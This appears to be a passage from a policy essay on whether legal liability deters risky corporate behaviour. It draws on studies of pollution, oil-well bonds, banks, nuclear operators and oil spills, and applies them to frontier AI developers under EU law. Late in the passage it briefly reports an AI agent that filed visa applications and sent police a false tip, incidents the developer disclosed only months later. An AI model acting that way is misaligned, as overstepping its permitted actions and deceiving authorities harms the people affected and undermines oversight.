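The rise in emissions, which may look small, doesn't measure the full effect of making polluters pay, because the ruling removed only the parent's liability and the subsidiary remained liable throughout. The study's main weaknesses are that plants report their own emissions and that pounds of chemicals are an imperfect measure of harm. The comparison is also valid only if the two groups of regions otherwise followed similar trends.

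The increase came mostly from subsidiaries with weak finances and from parents close to financial distress or with existing environmental liabilities. It was also concentrated in companies whose executives gained more from a volatile share price, as those with stock options do. Akey and Appel suggest that firms short of money cut pollution control to pay for more immediate needs.

A later study in the *Strategic Management Journal* found that one extra layer of companies in a corporate group was associated with 39% more toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. This is weaker evidence of causation, because a group that expects to pollute more has a reason to add layers.

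### Bonds for Texas oil producers

Oil drillers in Texas have to plug each well at the end of its life, since an open well can contaminate groundwater and leak methane. Many small drillers used to go out of business before doing so, leaving the state with "orphan" wells. In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every driller to post a bond, a guarantee from an outside company that pays the state if the driller does not. The amounts were modest, at $25,000 for a driller with ten wells. But the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that a bond's price depended on the driller's finances and safety record, so careless drillers paid more every year.

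The bond requirement took effect for each firm when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. Because the state assigned the renewal months, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) could compare firms that already needed a bond with similar firms that did not yet need one. The table shows the share of firms that left the industry in each year, with years starting in March.

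| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Many small drillers left, while the largest barely responded because they could already pay for their own wells. Orphan wells per lease fell by 65% and violations of water-protection rules by 25%. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled from a well, fell by 69%, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison. Some small drillers became more careful. Those with the worst records tended to leave, and most of their production passed to larger firms with better records.

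Boomhower separates the effect of liability from that of regulation unusually well, because he listed every other rule that the Texas regulator introduced or amended in 2001 and 2002 and found that they were mostly procedural. His blowout figures are the least reliable, because he could not match blowouts to individual firms and he measured the change from when the law passed, nine months before any driller needed a bond.

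Some of the old problem has since returned. The bond amounts date from the early 1990s, and plugging a well now costs $20,000 to $40,000, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow, contaminating land and water*. A $25,000 bond would pay to plug about one well in ten. Large companies sell ageing wells to smaller ones, which sell them on to owners who cannot afford to plug them. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found the same pattern in a wider American dataset. Low-revenue wells were especially likely to pass to lower-revenue firms. Wells that changed hands produced similar amounts afterwards but were less likely to be plugged.

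Every driller knows its wells will one day need plugging, so the bond brought forward a cost that was nearly certain. It is less clear that frontier AI developers would react as strongly to a liability with a 0.2% chance of arising each year, unless an insurer charged them a premium for that risk.

### Bankers with their own money at stake

A banker in nineteenth-century New England could lose personal wealth in the rare event that his bank failed, and creditors could often also take property that his wife had brought to the marriage. New marital property laws protected the wife's property, but only for couples who married after the laws changed. Two bankers in the same town could therefore have very different amounts at stake, depending on when they had married.

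*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) uses these dates to study banks between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. When the Long Depression came in 1873, these banks lost more capital and deposits. The effects were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most.

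Bankers who married later were presumably younger on average, so inexperience could also explain the effect, but it would not easily explain why the effect grew with the amount of protection. A greater problem in applying this evidence to AI developers is that these were local banks. Each manager knew his borrowers and could see what a bad loan might cost his household.

European liability law usually puts no such pressure on the managers of an AI developer. Victims claim against the company, and its shareholders bear the loss. The company may then sue its directors for breaching their duties, but it normally insures them. German law requires board members of a stock corporation to bear at least 10% of such a loss themselves, but the company may cap their share at one and a half times their fixed annual pay. Under that cap, a director with a fixed salary of €1 million might have to pay €1.5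 million after a catastrophe that cost the company €500 billion.

### Nuclear power

Studies of bonds and emissions can compare thousands of firms. There have been too few nuclear accidents for such comparisons, so the evidence on nuclear firms comes from individual cases and from the rules themselves.

Most European countries with nuclear plants belong to the Paris Convention of 1960 or the Vienna Convention of 1963. Both treaties make the operator of a plant strictly liable and require it to hold insurance or other financial security. They also channel liability, meaning victims can claim only against the operator, not the company that designed or built the reactor. Countries may cap the operator's liability, but since 2022 the revised Paris Convention has set a minimum of €700 million for most plants. The Japanese government estimated in 2023 that the Fukushima disaster would cost ¥23.4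 trillion, or about €150 billion, which is more than two hundred times that minimum.

Channelling gives victims a clear defendant and spares suppliers the cost of insuring the same risk twice. It also frees the reactor's designer from liability. If the EU copied the rule for AI and channelled claims to whoever runs a system, the hospital in Lyon would pay for harm caused by the pump agent and the developer would pay nothing, even though it could do far more to make the agent safe.

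The United States reaches a similar result through insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, an operator's policy also covers anyone else who might be liable. Estimates of the value of the Act's liability cap have ranged from about $600,000 to more than $20 million per reactor per year. They vary so widely because nobody knows how likely the worst accidents are, which is also the main difficulty in pricing the risk from AI.

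The 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island shows that liability can be a small part of an accident's cost. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, while the cleanup cost about $1 billion and the owner lost a nearly new reactor. An operator therefore had a strong reason to prevent a meltdown even if no neighbour could sue.

American nuclear plants became much more reliable after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In the early 1980s a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year, and by 2010 many went a whole year without an automatic shutdown. Some of the credit belongs to the inspection body the industry founded after the accident, which sends teams to each plant about every two years and lets chief executives see how their plants compare with others. The Price-Anderson Act gives companies a reason to cooperate, because after a serious accident at any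 plant, every operator can owe up to about $160 million for each reactor it owns, or $1.6 billion for a company with ten reactors.

But federal regulators imposed many new requirements in the same years, and operators also wanted to earn more by keeping their plants running. Operators had shared liability since 1975, four years before the accident, but had not created an inspection body in that time. The prospect of paying for a rival's meltdown seems to have influenced them much more after a meltdown had happened.

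Japanese law made nuclear operators strictly liable for unlimited damages but required them to hold only ¥120 billion of cover for each site. In 2008, engineers at TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at its Fukushima plant, far higher than the plant could withstand. Managers asked for further study and had not strengthened the defences when a wave of about that height hit in March 2011.

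TEPCO has since paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, but only with the help of a state-backed fund, and the government took control of the company in 2012. TEPCO's liability was therefore unlimited in law but limited in practice by what the company owned and by the state's need for electricity. Managers may have expected a rescue, or they may not have believed the calculation. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara that supports the second explanation. It found that Japan's nuclear governance encouraged a "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

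TEPCO's shareholders sued its managers over the Fukushima nuclear disaster, and in 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about ¥13.3 trillion, more than any individual could pay. The appeal court overturned the order in June 2025 because it did not think the executives could have foreseen such a large tsunami. An AI executive who ignored a worrying but disputed test result could use a similar defence.

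### Oil spills

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of oil off Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which made the owners and operators of ships and offshore wells strictly liable for cleanup and damages. The Act also required them to show in advance that they could pay up to certain amounts. It capped damages, but the cap does not apply if the company was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule.

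Some companies responded by doing less of the risky activity. In 1990, as Congress debated the Oil Pollution Act, Royal Dutch Shell announced that its own tankers would stop carrying crude oil to most American ports, citing the risk of unlimited liability. This did not necessarily make the voyages safer, because Shell's customers still wanted the oil and the replacement ships might belong to companies with less to lose.

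Tanker spills became much rarer, but liability cannot explain the whole decline. Worldwide, spills of more than 700 tonnes fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to 9 in the 1980s, 8 in the 1990s and 3 in the 2000s, according to the tanker owners' pollution federation. Most of the decline came before the Act, and it continued in countries where shipowners' liability remained capped.

The Act also required tankers to have double hulls. Tsz Leung Yip, Wayne Talley and Di Jin estimated in 2011 that a double hull reduced the average size of a spill in a tanker accident by 62%. Few owners had fitted one before the law required it, though an owner who expected to pay for every spill might have done so. The regulation probably did more than liability, because inspectors could easily see whether a ship complied.

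Offshore drilling is a harder test of whether liability deters, because the company at fault could pay. On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while working on a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for almost three months. By 2018, the disaster had cost BP about $65 billion. The statutory cap on damages was $75 million, but BP agreed not to rely on it, and a court found in 2014 that the company had been grossly negligent.

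When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, the well was almost six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget, according to the presidential commission that investigated. Each day cost BP about $1 million. A shortcut that saved a day made financial sense only if it raised the chance of a $65 billion disaster by less than one in 65,000. BP's managers made several decisions that saved time, and the commission found no adequate system for checking how those decisions affected the risk.

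BP's blowout doesn't by itself show that liability fails to deter, because careful companies have accidents too and nobody counts the blowouts that liability prevented. But BP had the assets to pay damages, the harm was easy to attribute, and victims could sue in American courts, so its behaviour is hard to explain by limited assets or problems of proof. Either its managers thought a blowout was almost impossible, or the people making daily decisions were thinking about the schedule.

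In July 2010 four other oil companies, Exxon, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell, announced that they would spend $1 billion on equipment to contain a deep-water blowout. Nothing in the law had prevented them from building it earlier. The bill BP faced probably influenced them, but so did a government ban on deep-water drilling and the prospect of tighter rules, which came soon afterwards.

Only about $10 billion of BP's bill was fines and penalties, so a mainly compensatory system can produce a very large sum. But the bill would probably have been smaller under European law. The US Oil Pollution Act lets businesses claim lost profits even when the oil has not touched their property, and it lets public authorities claim for damage to nature. The EU's Product Liability Directive (PLD) covers neither kind of loss.

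### Why managers may discount distant losses

A manager who will probably leave before the firm has to pay damages has little personal reason to prevent the harm. Over five years in the job, a manager who refuses the €2 billion delay has about a 99% chance of leaving with a better record than a more cautious colleague.

Pressure to meet short-term targets makes this worse. In a survey of 401 American financial executives that John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal published in 2005, 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Safety tests, like maintenance, are easy to cut because the saving is immediate and the harm may never occur.

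Managers also tend to be too sure of their forecasts. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey asked chief financial officers for a range that had an 80% chance of containing the stock market's return over the next year. The return fell within the range only 36% of the time. Extreme outcomes were therefore much more common than the executives expected, even though they followed the market closely. Someone equally overconfident about an AI model would underestimate the chance of the worst outcomes.

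Ignoring remote losses can be rational for a company. Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales studied internal documents about DuPont's use of C8, a toxic chemical that reached drinking water near its plant in West Virginia. Managers discussed the legal risk in 1984 and kept using C8. In 2017, DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 claims. At a discount rate of 10%, that payment was worth only about $29 million in 1984, even if DuPont had been certain it would have to pay. Shapira and Zingales concluded that polluting had been a rational choice for the company, although it harmed society.

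The remedy depends on the explanation. If managers underestimate the danger, a regulator or an insurer can correct them by insisting on a test or charging a premium. If they are right that the company probably won't have to pay, better information won't help, and the law has to forbid the conduct or increase what they expect to pay.

Fear of falling behind rivals can also stop a well-informed manager from being careful. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Those conditions suggest that Anthropic did not want to slow down alone. Liability can help only if it applies to rivals too.

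### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

Frontier developers can pay for the harm from ordinary accidents, as could the largest Texas drillers, which did not react to the bond. But they could not pay for a €5,000 billion catastrophe, so in that case they resemble the smallest drillers. The Texas results suggest that requiring such firms to hold security can change their behaviour, but also that many of the weakest would leave the market. If there are only about five frontier developers, one leaving would matter much more than a small driller leaving. It might also make the others safer by reducing the pressure to release models quickly.

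Dividing a business into small companies is harder in AI than in chemicals, because a small company could not borrow enough to train a frontier model. Running a finished model is much cheaper, so a developer could license its model to a start-up with few assets, which could then offer agents to power companies. This arrangement would not protect the developer from every claim, because under the PLD the maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product. It would give more protection against claims for business losses, which require proof of the developer's own fault.

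AI companies pay many of their managers largely in shares or options, and some developers are spending their cash very quickly. If AI managers respond to pay and financial distress like the executives in Akey and Appel's study, both the equity pay and the rapid spending would further weaken the effect of liability.

Other differences make AI developers easier to deter. Founders still run several of the leading companies, so short tenure is less of a problem than at an ordinary corporation. The harm may also come sooner than the diseases Ringleb and Wiggins studied, because a model that causes a catastrophe could well do so within a year or two of its release. Liability seems remote mostly because it is unlikely and a court case would take years.

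AI developers also seem less likely than TEPCO or BP to be surprised by a disaster. Axios reported in October that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic had privately been planning for one, most likely a cyberattack that shuts down banking, the internet, power or water. It also reported that top executives and researchers believe a major incident is inevitable, though Kahn notes that Axios named no specific sources. If the report is right, they aren't overconfident about the technology in general, but each may still expect the disaster to come from somebody else's model.

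### What developers say about liability

Axios described preparations for political and public anger but did not mention lawsuits. This may only reflect what its sources chose to discuss, but the events of the autumn suggest that developers have good reason to worry more about governments than about lawsuits. Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had filled in visa applications and sent the police a false tip. It had told the affected authorities only months after the incidents. The White House then ordered frontier developers to report all such incidents immediately and help repair any damage, which changed the companies' duties faster than any court could have.

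Financial commentary before Anthropic's IPO had a similar emphasis. In *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, Roytburg (2026) identified the problem as the government's power to shut the company down. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* listed legal liability as one possible result of a failure, alongside tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and the loss of business customers' trust. It also advised investors to check whether stronger safeguards could delay products or reduce what Anthropic earns from its best models. Shareholders who see safeguards as a risk to revenue may press managers to limit them, which would counteract the incentive that liability creates.

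Anthropic's warning to investors about the limits of insurance shows that its lawyers had thought about very large claims. It is poor evidence that the prospect of such claims affects how Anthropic builds its models, because American companies list almost every conceivable risk in such filings, partly to protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits. An internal document that gave expected damages as a reason to test or postpone a model would be better evidence. Courts obtained documents of that kind from DuPont, but only decades after the company made its decision.

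It will be very hard to isolate the PLD's effect on how carefully developers test their models. The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, so researchers could compare testing before and after that date. But the Commission gained its power to enforce the AI Act only four months earlier, so either law could explain greater care in 2027. Developers also tend to release the same models across Europe, so there is no equivalent of Louisiana to compare with.
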